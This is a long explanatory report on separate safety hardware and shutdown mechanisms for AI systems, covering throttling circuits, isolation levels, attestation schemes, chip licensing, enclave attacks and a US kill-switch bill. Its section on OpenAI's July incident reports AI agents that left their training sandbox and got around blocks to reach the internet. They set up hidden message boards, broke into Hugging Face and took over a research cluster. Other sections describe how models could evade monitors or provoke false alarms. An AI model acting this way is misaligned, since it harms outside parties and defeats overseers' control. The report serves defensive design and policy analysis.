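
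The second machine is a small rover that drives along a corridor. It has a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The monitor uses only the lidar, because distance estimates from camera images are less accurate and harder to certify. It divides the space around the rover into three zones:

- In the outer zone, the rover may drive at up to 1.5 m/s.
- In the middle zone, the limit is 1 m/s.
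- In the inner zone, the rover stops, and a person has to confirm before the neural network may drive again.

The researchers had to set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, which would have made the formula with a fixed braking value unreliable. They then sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones slowed it enough to prevent a collision. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds, the time between two lidar measurements. At 3 m/s, the rover would travel 30 cm in that time.

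In another test, a simulated attack doubled the neural network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, apparently because the network had never driven that fast in training. It entered the outer zone repeatedly and the middle zone briefly, and the monitor reduced its speed each time. The rover completed the 20-metre course without an emergency stop.

This shows that the limit works when the network's output is wrong, but it is a weak test of the separation between the domains. The researchers deliberately left open the channel the "attacker" used to change the speed, and nobody tried to break the hypervisor. On the rover, even the trusted domain runs Linux, though without internet access or unneeded services, so the trusted computing base is much larger than the monitor.

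### Slowing the model

A safety processor may find some evidence that a model has broken a rule, but not enough to justify stopping it. Ma and colleagues at Princeton University designed their throttling circuits for this situation. The circuits restrict a graphics processor's memory. The graphics processor keeps its full capacity for arithmetic but spends most of its time waiting for data.

The researchers tested four controls on a simulated A100, an NVIDIA chip for data centres. Each control needs two measurements because a language model works in two phases. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which mostly requires fetching data from memory. The table shows how much each phase slows down at the strongest setting, which is one eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay.

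| What the circuit restricts | Loss while reading | Loss while writing | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the large cache that all cores share | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles |
| Delay before that cache responds | 3% | 80% | – |
| Rate at which that cache responds | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
| Access to the small, fast memory inside each core | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles |

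The circuits switch within one cycle, but the program takes longer to settle at its new speed. The large cache is the slowest to settle because data already in it stays usable until other data replaces it. At the A100's 1,410 million cycles per second, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a mistake. The missing entry is for a control that mainly creates a long delay at the end of a calculation, so the researchers couldn't measure its settling time in the same way.

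An operator has to choose the control that fits the phase, which is either reading the prompt or writing the answer. Suppose a model needs one second to read a prompt and nine to write the answer. Restricting the size of the cache raises the total from 10 seconds to about 14, while adding delay to the cache raises it to about 46.

Each control needs at most about 10,000 extra bits of storage, which is negligible on such a chip. The researchers also tested the controls on six programs unrelated to language models, such as scientific simulations and graphics. With one exception, the memory controls slowed these far less than the language model, but switching off some of the chip's cores slowed almost everything. A hospital that runs an agent and image processing on the same chip could therefore use the memory controls to slow the agent and keep most of its other work going.

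Ma and colleagues see two benefits in cutting a model's computing power. If the model has to give equally good answers, it takes longer, so people have more time to investigate. After an 80% cut, for example, it does only six minutes' worth of work in the half hour its operators spend discussing what to do. If the model has to keep up its speed instead, it must switch to a weaker and presumably less dangerous version.

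How much slowing the chip helps depends on the kind of harm. A long search for security flaws takes five times as long, so someone may notice it, but sending out a stolen password takes only a moment even on a slow chip. Slowing one chip also achieves little if the model is running on a thousand others at full speed.

The warehouse robot's braking must not depend on a slowed model. If slowing the model by 80% increased the time between its commands from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the robot's stopping distance would grow from 0.48 m to 1.12 m.

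The circuits rely on another system to detect a broken rule, and Ma and colleagues only sketch two possibilities for it. A detector on the chip could classify the model's behaviour, though this depends on progress in understanding what happens inside neural networks. Alternatively, a trusted authority outside the chip could send a signed command, and the chip would check the signature. They require the path from the detector to the circuits to be as well protected as the circuits themselves. If the detector runs as ordinary software on the host, a model that takes over the host can stop it from activating the circuits.

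### Cutting connections and power

Disconnecting a model means finding every connection it can use, and OpenAI's staff removed only some of them during the July incident. Agents in a training environment had been misusing Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, to reach the internet and leave messages for each other. The security team began investigating on 5 July, after the service had broken down. The team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials (passwords and access keys) and later rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had found another way to the internet and set up a new message board by 8 July, days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

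The security team did not yet understand how the agents were using the service, although another team had noticed some of this activity in late May. A switch on the only cable out of the building would have worked without that knowledge, but it would also have stopped everyone else's work.

Some products revoke an agent's credentials instead of its network connection. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This can be true only for services that check the revoked credentials. An agent that has found someone else's password, as OpenAI's agents did, can still use it.

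Removing power is the most thorough response, though Axios points out that powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so no single switch can turn them off. For the robot, one switch is enough if its brakes work without electricity. Many machines have brakes that electricity holds open and a spring closes when the power fails. Even these brakes can do harm, because locked wheels make it harder to free someone whose foot the robot has trapped.

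### Guillotine's six levels

Mickens and colleagues turn such responses into a fixed scale of isolation levels for Guillotine.

| Level | What happens to the model | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | It uses its ports under the normal rules | Work with it as usual |
| 2. Probation | It gets fewer inputs or outputs, or the system records more | Work with it under restrictions |
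| 3. Severed | It loses all its ports but keeps its power | Examine its memory, or give it simulated replies |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and network and power cables are disconnected | Reconnect the cables and start again |
| 5. Decapitation | As level 4, but with the cables damaged | Start again after replacing the cables by hand |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware | Build a new data centre |

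The third level is probably the most useful, because the model can't affect anything outside but the hypervisor cores can still read its memory, so an investigator can find out what it was doing. The offline level also cuts power to the hypervisor cores. Ordinary memory loses its contents without power, so an investigator would have only the records saved earlier. Going offline makes sense mainly when the hypervisor itself may have failed, and Guillotine does so automatically if the hypervisor software detects an internal error.

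The control console, a computer used by administrators, manages the isolation levels. It connects to the hypervisor cores through wires that the model cores cannot reach. If the misbehaviour detector raises an alarm, the console moves the system to a stricter level. The hypervisor software can only tighten the isolation, so an attacker who takes over the software cannot use it to return the system to a milder level.

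The console has seven administrators. Any three can vote to tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five votes. If a model persuaded four administrators to help it, they would be one vote short of relaxing the isolation, and the other three could still tighten it. If it persuaded five, they could relax the isolation, and the remaining two would be too few to restore it.

The same rule also lets three administrators shut the system down and keep it down, because the other four are one vote short of restarting it. As described, three votes are enough for immolation as well as probation. A designer might prefer to require more votes for a step that destroys a building, or at least a check that nobody is inside.

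The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange a heartbeat, a regular message that shows the sender is still working. If either side stops receiving it, Guillotine goes offline, so an attacker who cuts the wire shuts the model down.

Deciding how many missing heartbeats to tolerate is difficult. Suppose the system sends one per second and loses one in a million by accident. If it shut down after one missing heartbeat, it would shut down needlessly about every 12 days. Waiting for three in a row would almost eliminate accidental shutdowns, provided the losses were independent, but a real failure would go unnoticed for two seconds longer. That delay is acceptable for a language model in a data centre but far too long for the warehouse robot.

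### False alarms

Harmful actions are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the software agent makes 10,000 requests a day, one of which is harmful. A detector that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly reports 1% of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real one.

Frequent false alarms are a nuisance if the processor only refuses the request, but they make the agent unusable if the processor disconnects it each time. Staff investigating the alarms will probably start dismissing them unread after a week, including the real one. The processor should require stronger evidence for more severe responses.

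Requiring two detectors to agree gives stronger evidence that a rule was broken. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same request in 0.01% of cases. At 10,000 harmless requests a day, that means one false alarm instead of 100. But the pair misses a harmful request whenever either detector does, so if each misses 1%, the pair misses about 2%. The extra misses may be worth accepting before removing power, but not before refusing a connection, since a wrong refusal does little harm.

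Designers also reduce false alarms by moving the limit. The rover's corridor was about two metres wide, and cautious zones at its sides would have stopped it constantly. The researchers made those zones smaller and relied on the neural network's normal top speed of 1 m/s to prevent collisions there. This was reasonable for their experiment, but part of the safety margin at the sides then depended on the neural network, which the monitor was supposed to limit.

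Missed alarms are at least as serious. Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks and ran each one ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in every run and caught only eight in every run, Axios reports. The misses were not independent, so a model could have repeated one of those 20 methods with little risk of being caught. A shutdown switch, however fast, would not have helped against them because the monitor never detected them.

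### Deliberate shutdowns

If a system shuts down easily, an attacker can shut it down at a bad moment without having to defeat the safety processor. Anyone with a cardboard box can stop the rover, and it stays there until a person confirms that it may continue. Someone could disrupt a company's agents by hiding text in a web page to set off a detector.

This matters most when people depend on the system. If an AI model controls the pumps of a waterworks, a forged alarm that cuts power to the model could stop a town's water supply. Such a system needs a fallback controller that can keep the pumps running during a shutdown, even if the service is worse.

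A model could also trigger false alarms itself. After enough of them, its operators might raise the detector's threshold or switch the detector off, and the next violation would go through. An agent that tripped the detector twenty times a day by mistake could have the same effect on tired staff. The safety processor should therefore record who or what caused each alarm, and changing the threshold should require as many approvals as any other relaxation of the rules.

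Mild, temporary responses limit what an attacker can gain. A processor that refuses connections for a minute, then for ten minutes if violations continue, causes little disruption when the alarm is false. But these responses also give a patient attacker more attempts, so they don't suit actions that cause serious harm the first time.

### OpenAI's automatic shutdown

A letter dated 2 September 2026 to two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, said that OpenAI engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. Several outlets reported the plan that month. Casar criticised OpenAI for not including the logs of the July incident that the lawmakers had asked for.

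The shutdown itself was still manual. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* reports that automated alerts could already page researchers and security engineers, who were expected to pause the activity after a particularly severe alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The Next Web (2026), drawing on the company's own account, reports that OpenAI was working towards responses graded by severity, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the end goal.

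Under the 30-minute rule, the activity is supposed to pause if the responders can't agree or don't understand the alert, which is a sensible default. But someone still has to stop it, and in half an hour an agent could send out 18 gigabytes of data at 10 megabytes per second.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, 30 minutes would have been short enough in that case. The break-in actually began on 11 July, and the alert that led to its discovery came on 19 July. OpenAI's claim is hard to assess because the company also says it used lessons from its investigation to make the monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved, so the monitor should do well on this incident.

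The monitor is an AI system that reads the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. In July, the models wrote very openly in this text. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then considered going ahead anyway. A monitor would have had little trouble catching that. But Mickens and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match what determines its behaviour, and a model that wrote less openly would be much harder to catch.

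There is no public evidence that the shutdown relies on separate hardware. The main safeguards OpenAI lists in its account of the incident are more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access, tighter control of the models' weights and more computing power for reading chains of thought. The press reports describe a software monitor and people who respond to it, but mention no separate processor or switch. OpenAI may be planning such hardware, since it has described the autonomous shutdown only as a goal.

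The July incident suggests a reason to use a separate processor. On 19 July, the agents gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster that supported its virtual machines, so they could probably have switched off any monitor or shutdown program running on that cluster.

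## Signed rules, attestation and who holds the keys

Administrator access to a cluster would not help an agent get around a safety processor on separate hardware, unless that access also let the agent send the processor new software. Nearly every safety processor can receive updates, because engineers find flaws and rules go out of date, so it must be able to distinguish genuine updates from forged ones. Regulators and customers also need a way to verify which rules the processor is applying, since they usually cannot look inside it.

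### From power-on to the first rule

The usual method relies on digital signatures, which the processor checks with a public key that matches the signer's secret key. The manufacturer builds the public key and a small start-up program into the chip in a form that nobody can rewrite. When the warehouse robot's safety processor receives power, it goes through these steps:

1. The built-in program reads the next program from ordinary storage and checks its signature.
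2. If the signature is valid, that program starts. If not, the processor halts and the motors stay off.
3. The new program checks the one after it in the same way, until the program that applies the rules is running.
4. That program checks the signature on the rule file and loads the rules.

Governable AI uses signatures this way for both its module and its rules. Each step depends on the one before it, so the built-in program and the public key matter most, and a mistake in either lasts as long as the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) prefers to wire the public key into the circuit rather than write it into memory after manufacture, so that nobody can insert a different key by accident or on purpose.

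The signature check itself can be faulty. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check signed microcode, the internal instructions that control how a processor carries out its operations. An attacker could therefore get malicious microcode accepted as genuine.

### Old versions and missing updates

A valid signature doesn't expire by itself. Suppose version 4 of the robot's rule file set the minimum distance at 0.3 m, and version 7 raised it to 0.5 m after an accident. Version 4 still has a valid signature, so a warehouse manager who kept a copy could install it again.

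The processor can prevent this by storing the number of the newest version it has accepted and refusing anything lower. The number has to be in memory that can only count upwards, such as a row of antifuses, which are tiny connections that the chip can make once and never undo. Each update uses up one antifuse. Petrie estimates that 2,000 would be enough for a chip that needs daily approval for five years.

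Raising the number too early is also a problem, because if version 8 crashes, the processor can no longer return to version 7 and the robot stands still until someone signs version 9. It is better to raise the number only after version 8 has run reliably for a while, although version 7 stays usable during that time.

A counter also can't force the manager to install version 7. The signers could give each rule file an expiry date, after which the robot stops, but the processor then needs a clock that the manager can't set back. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on governing AI chips, includes a tamper-protected real-time clock in its design for similar reasons. Earlier expiry dates bring stricter rules into force sooner, but they also stop every robot in the warehouse if the file expires while the signers' office is closed for a long holiday.

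### Several key holders

Anyone who steals the secret key can sign rules of their own, and if the owner loses it, nobody can sign new ones. Designers can reduce both risks by giving separate keys to several people and requiring a minimum number of signatures. In this example, each key has a 2% chance of theft and a 2% chance of loss per year, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can sign a rule | Chance that nobody can sign a new rule |
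|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | almost 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 5 of 5 | almost 0 | 9.6% |

Requiring three of five keys is about 250 times better than a single key on both counts. But if all five holders keep their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw in that model exposes all five keys. Five employees of one company are also a weak safeguard against the company itself, because one director can tell them all to sign.

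The number of signatures required can depend on the change. Similarly, in Guillotine, relaxing the isolation takes more votes than tightening it. For the robot, the manager alone might be allowed to lower the maximum speed, while raising it would also need signatures from the manufacturer and a safety inspector.

A misplaced decimal point can get through even when several people sign an update, because the other signers will catch it only if they read the file. People who sign an update every week will probably stop reading it, so it helps if the signing device displays only the values that have changed.

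### One attestation from measurement to verification

Outsiders can't see the processor make these checks. An attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running, is meant to give them evidence that it does. Attestations usually come from a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine. Amazon's cloud service offers one called a Nitro enclave.

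*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses such an enclave to address a simple form of cheating. A developer offers an AI agent on a chat service and claims that a safety filter checks every answer. Users cannot tell whether the filter exists, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's instructions to prove it.

Suppose a user asks this agent for financial advice and requests proof.

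1. **Measurement.** Before the conversation, the developer loads a public program into the enclave. The program contains the filter and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. While it loads, the enclave computes its hash, m.
2. **Loading the agent.** The program then takes in the developer's private agent. This happens after the measurement, so m reveals nothing about the agent.
3. **Answering.** The agent answers the user's question x with the response r, and the filter does its work. The program computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r).
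4. **Signing.** The enclave puts m and d into a document and signs it with a key that the developer can't read.
5. **Verification.** The user receives the response and the document, and checks three things. The signature must lead back to Amazon's published certificate. The value m must match the hash of the public program, which anyone can compute from its source code. And d must match the hash of the question the user asked and the response that arrived.

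If the developer removes the filter, m changes. If the developer rewrites the response afterwards, d no longer matches it, and editing the document invalidates its signature. The user can check all of this offline, without access to the machine.

The proof covers only that one response. A developer could run a second copy of the agent without a filter for users who don't ask for proof, and send only the users who do ask to the enclave. Customers can prevent this by insisting on an attestation with every response.

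### What Proof-of-Guardrail measured

Jin and colleagues tested their system with the open-source agent OpenClaw, using GPT-5.1 as its language model. One filter was the classifier Llama Guard 3. The other was Loki, which extracts factual claims from a response and checks them by searching the web.

| Step | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks for unsafe content | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | +30% |
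| The agent writes its response in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | +38% |
| Loki checks the facts | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | +28% |
| The agent writes its response in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | +25% |
| The enclave produces the attestation | – | 0.10 s | – |

Encryption and routing network traffic out of the enclave cause most of the delay. With Llama Guard 3, the whole process took about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, a difference that a person in a chat would hardly mind. Times varied a lot between responses, so the measured overhead is rough. Checking an attestation took the user five milliseconds.

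The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that could otherwise run the agent. This is mainly because the enclave has to hold a complete Linux system in memory, with everything the filter needs. The monthly cost rises from about $8 to about $140, which is negligible for a bank but not for a hobbyist.

The researchers also simulated tampering by changing a line of the filter's code ten times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times. The verification detected every change. These tests show that the researchers had connected the parts correctly, but they did not include attempts to break the enclave or deceive the filter.

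The filter itself performed much worse. Llama Guard 3 recognised 54% of the unsafe examples, so the other 46% would have passed with a valid attestation. Of the examples it flagged as unsafe, 41% were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false claims but rejected 39% of the true ones. Jin and colleagues explicitly warn developers not to advertise the attestation as proof of safety. They are right to do so, because a user who sees a green tick in a chat window is likely to think it means the response is safe.

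A dishonest developer can deliberately look for such mistakes. The filter has to be public for the user to compute m, so the developer can test wordings on a private copy until one gets through. The private agent might also attack the program from inside the enclave. To prevent this, the researchers suggest accepting only written instructions from the developer, not executable code.

In the tests, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, and the program sent each message to an outside service that hosts the model. The attestation therefore proves only that the program asked this service for a judgement, so the user has to trust the service to run the right model. Running the filter inside the enclave would remove this dependence but require a larger and more expensive machine.

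### KNOX and its record of an agent's actions

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses attestation to document everything an agent does. The system is designed as a regulatory sandbox, an isolated environment where authorities can observe an AI system before it goes on the market. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up such sandboxes but doesn't specify the technology.

KNOX uses one language model to plan and another to act. The planner reads the user's request before outside text can influence the plan, and lists the tool calls the task needs, in order and with their inputs. For a request to collect product reviews and e-mail a summary, the list might contain one call to fetch the reviews and one to send the e-mail. The second model, the executor, proposes one call at a time. A reference monitor compares the hash of each proposed call with the hash of the expected one and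 blocks any call that differs in tool, input or position. If a review contains planted instructions to send the user's contacts to a stranger, the executor may propose that call, but the monitor will block it because it isn't on the list.

The monitor also stops the agent if the agent reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of attempts, and uses a third language model to check whether each disclosure of personal data complies with the law. Filters in the Linux kernel restrict the files and system functions that a tool can use.

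Every decision goes into a record that nobody can quietly edit. Entry number i has its own hash, mᵢ, and the monitor combines it with everything before it:

cᵢ = Hash(cᵢ₋₁, i, mᵢ).

If someone deletes the third of 50 entries, every later value changes, including the last. The hardware therefore needs to attest only the final value and a second hash covering the record's branches when several agents work in parallel. Regulators in different countries can then check the same record without trusting each other or the developer.

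An Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor shield the models and the monitor from the rest of the server, including its operating system, and sign the statements. Only software separates the agent from the monitor, because both run in the same protected virtual machine. An attacker who took over that virtual machine's Linux kernel would presumably control both.

The threat model is also narrow. It covers an untrusted server and an outsider who plants instructions in material the agent reads. The models are standard and come from trusted public sources, and attacks that need physical access are out of scope. Duddu and colleagues admit that side channels could still leak information about the models or the task.

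They tested the monitor with 40 simulated services, from Gmail to a command line, and executors from three model families.

| What the monitor checks | How it decides | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Exact comparison | 100% | 100% |
| System functions requested through the monitor | Exact comparison | 100% | 100% |
| Stop conditions | Exact comparison | 100% | 100% |
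| Data-protection law | Language model | 82% to 100% | 90% to 96% |

The perfect scores follow almost directly from the design, since an exact comparison rejects every difference. This suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, but works much less well when an agent must read something before deciding what to do next. The tests give little information about such tasks because the simulated services returned only placeholder answers. The paper accepts that the monitor may block harmless actions, which is reasonable in a test environment but would annoy people in everyday use.

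When the researchers also let tools misbehave from the inside, some actions never reached the monitor. On its own, it prevented only 74 of 100 violations, and the kernel filters were needed to prevent the rest. Those filters are the weakest part of the attestation. The hardware's signed statement covers the software that started and the list of permitted functions, but it doesn't directly prove that the filters for a particular request were installed. The researchers know how to add that proof but leave it for later.

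The added record-keeping, hashing and signing took less than 1% of the running time in every test. Producing the hardware's statement took about four milliseconds, while the agents ran for seconds or minutes. The 1% figure excludes the general slowdown from running a model in a protected environment, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks, and apparently also the time the third model takes for its legal analysis.

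### Chips that need permission to compute

Signatures can also control whether an AI chip works. The 2024 memo proposes an early form of the Guarantee Processor, which would share a sealed case with the AI chip. In one version, the AI chip can load instructions only after this processor has approved them. The rules could, for example, limit the number of calculations in a training run or require a current licence for large computations. To change the rules without replacing the hardware, a group of governments could jointly sign new firmware and broadcast it at regular intervals.

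The memo requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without destroying the chip. A fine mesh or a radio signal inside the case would detect an intruder, and a small incendiary charge might then burn the chip. One option is a circuit that needs electricity to hold the charge back, so that an intruder couldn't disable it by cutting the power. The chip would then also destroy itself if its battery ran out in a shipping container, so the memo suggests supplying power during transport.

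According to the memo, convincing prototypes were possible by the end of 2025. In June of that year, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described the modules as conceptual. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea further in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a three-part study for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The technical part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also considers adding the hardware to existing accelerators.

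Petrie's embedded off-switch abandons the single secure processor, because an attacker could concentrate on it. Instead, each AI chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would do some simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as sending data left or right. To keep working, a block needs a steady supply of licences:

1. The block generates a random one-time number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
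2. An authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for this number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Nobody can reliably send a shutdown command to a stolen chip in a shielded room, but this design doesn't need one, since the chip stops when the licences stop arriving. The one-time number prevents the owner from using an old licence again. It has 128 bits, so even after a million chips with a thousand blocks each have used two licences per block a day for five years, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁶. (The paper counts ten times too many licences, which makes no practical difference.)

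A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. Their number is the main defence. Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damaging the chip in 99.9% of attempts. The chance of disabling all 10,000 is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 22,000. A model that keeps trying to pass a filter needs to succeed only once, but this attacker can't afford a single failure.

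The calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. But a design flaw would be present in all 10,000, and anyone who stole the signing key could produce valid licences for every block. Petrie therefore wants several different block designs on each chip, including one without cryptography, and different keys for different batches of chips. The paper reports no built chip or simulation. New hardware also takes years to design, and replacing existing hardware takes even longer.

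Both proposals regulate computation, while the rest of a safety processor's work is to check a model's actions. A licence permits a certain amount of computing for any purpose. On a licensed chip, the warehouse robot's model could still request two metres per second next to a person, and the software agent could send out a password using very little of its computing allowance. A guarantee processor could examine the size and structure of a computation, but this reveals little about whether the resulting e-mail is harmful. Petrie mentions licences for particular models as future work, but even those would approve a model rather than its actions.

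The off-switch is also slow, because licences should last for days so that chips can keep working through network failures. If the authoriser decides on Monday to stop a dangerous model and its chips have licences until Friday, the model can keep running until then. This delay is acceptable for stolen chips but not for an emergency, which needs a switch that works immediately.

### Attacks on the hardware that signs

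An attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. In 2025, researchers disclosed several attacks on Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In attacks of this kind, someone with physical access attaches a device between the processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM and WireTap work on an older type of memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on the current type, DDR5.

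The TEE.fail attack can extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. An operator with such a key can run an agent without its filter and sign a statement that the filter is running, and the user's checks would all succeed. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also undermine the protected mode of NVIDIA's graphics processors, so an operator could run an AI workload unprotected while claiming that it is protected. Unmitigated Risk estimates that the equipment for the attack costs about $1,000.

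SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix requires changing the circuits that encrypt memory. Intel once sold a consumer version that resisted this class of attack but discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that AMD has introduced mitigations for some memory attacks. Duddu and colleagues concede that KNOX's guarantees would apply only after manufacturers have added defences.

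Physical attacks matter mainly for the last of the four threats, an operator who wants to remove the limit. An operator who owns the machine can open the case and already controls the operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that TEE.fail requires that control as well as physical access. The attacks are irrelevant when a model misreads a camera image. They help an outsider who plants instructions in a web page, or a model that acts against its limits, only if the outsider or the model persuades somebody to attach the device.

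The machine's location therefore matters a great deal. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the developer whom the user distrusts rents a machine in Amazon's building and has no physical access to it, so the user has to trust Amazon instead. If a company runs the hardware on its own premises, an outsider should give its attestations much less weight.

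*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that is more worrying for the other threats because it needs only software. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor of AMD's EPYC Milan, a generation of server chips, and extracted the root secret behind its attestation keys. A model that had taken over the host could in principle exploit a flaw of this kind without human help. The finding applies to one generation of chips, but it is a good reason to keep the robot's speed limit on a separate controller that doesn't depend on attestation.

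### Who may order a shutdown

Cryptography can establish that the right people signed an order, but someone has to decide who those people are. Petrie leaves this question out of scope, but mentions national regulators or countries party to an agreement as possibilities.

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in Congress on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off all users or individual accounts, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as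 slowing the system or moving its work to a backup. The bill doesn't prescribe separate hardware, so a software switch could satisfy it.

The Secretary could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, hiding from a monitor, and a loss of control. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their consent, so this is a one-of-one key in the terms of the earlier table.

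A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, and it doesn't describe how a system gets permission to restart.

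Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who considers the power "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. He doesn't estimate how likely misuse is, but it is a reasonable concern. A Secretary could call an embarrassing but harmless episode a loss of control and shut down a company that had criticised the government. Even if a court overturned the order weeks later, the company might already have lost its customers.

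The bill may also miss the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents left their environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The requirement that the company offers the system to others would still be an obstacle to covering the attack.

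On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. He will then be one of the leaders of the new Democratic majority, which should help. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds interest in mandatory kill switches in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government. In the remaining weeks, Congress seemed more occupied with chip exports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe efforts to add export restrictions to the annual defence bill.

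Dividing the power among several holders makes misuse harder, but the effect depends on whether chips shut down when signatures are given or when they are withheld. If an order to stop requires three of five signatures, one corrupt official can't issue it. Chips with embedded off-switches stop when they lack a signed licence. If five countries hold keys and a licence needs all five signatures, any one of them can switch off everyone's chips by not signing. If a licence needs only three, it takes three countries withholding their signatures to switch the chips off.

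Lost keys have the same effect as refusal. An attacker who destroyed every key would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. But each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

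## How separate safety controllers have worked and failed in practice

Factories, cars and aircraft have used separate safety controllers for decades, which has left a record of accidents and attacks to learn from. Designs for AI systems mostly lack such a record. Most of these industrial and vehicle controllers are simpler than a chip that needs signed licences. They compare a few measurements with fixed limits and stop the machine when one passes its limit.

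### Industrial robots

Engineers rate a safety function, such as "stop when someone opens the gate", by how rarely it has a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves it unable to work when needed. The machinery standard ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and the broader standard IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL).

| Performance level | Rough equivalent | At most one dangerous failure in | Example from the 2025 robot standard |
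|---|---|---|---|
| b | SIL 1 | 100,000 hours | Most functions of very weak robots |
| c | SIL 1 | 330,000 hours | Emergency stop |
| d | SIL 2 | 1 million hours | Protective stop, reduced speed |
| e | SIL 3 | 10 million hours | – |

A company with 1,000 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulates 6 million operating hours annually. At the worst failure rate that level d permits, it should expect six dangerous failures of a given safety function every year. A failure can hurt somebody only if the robot needs the function before anyone notices the fault.

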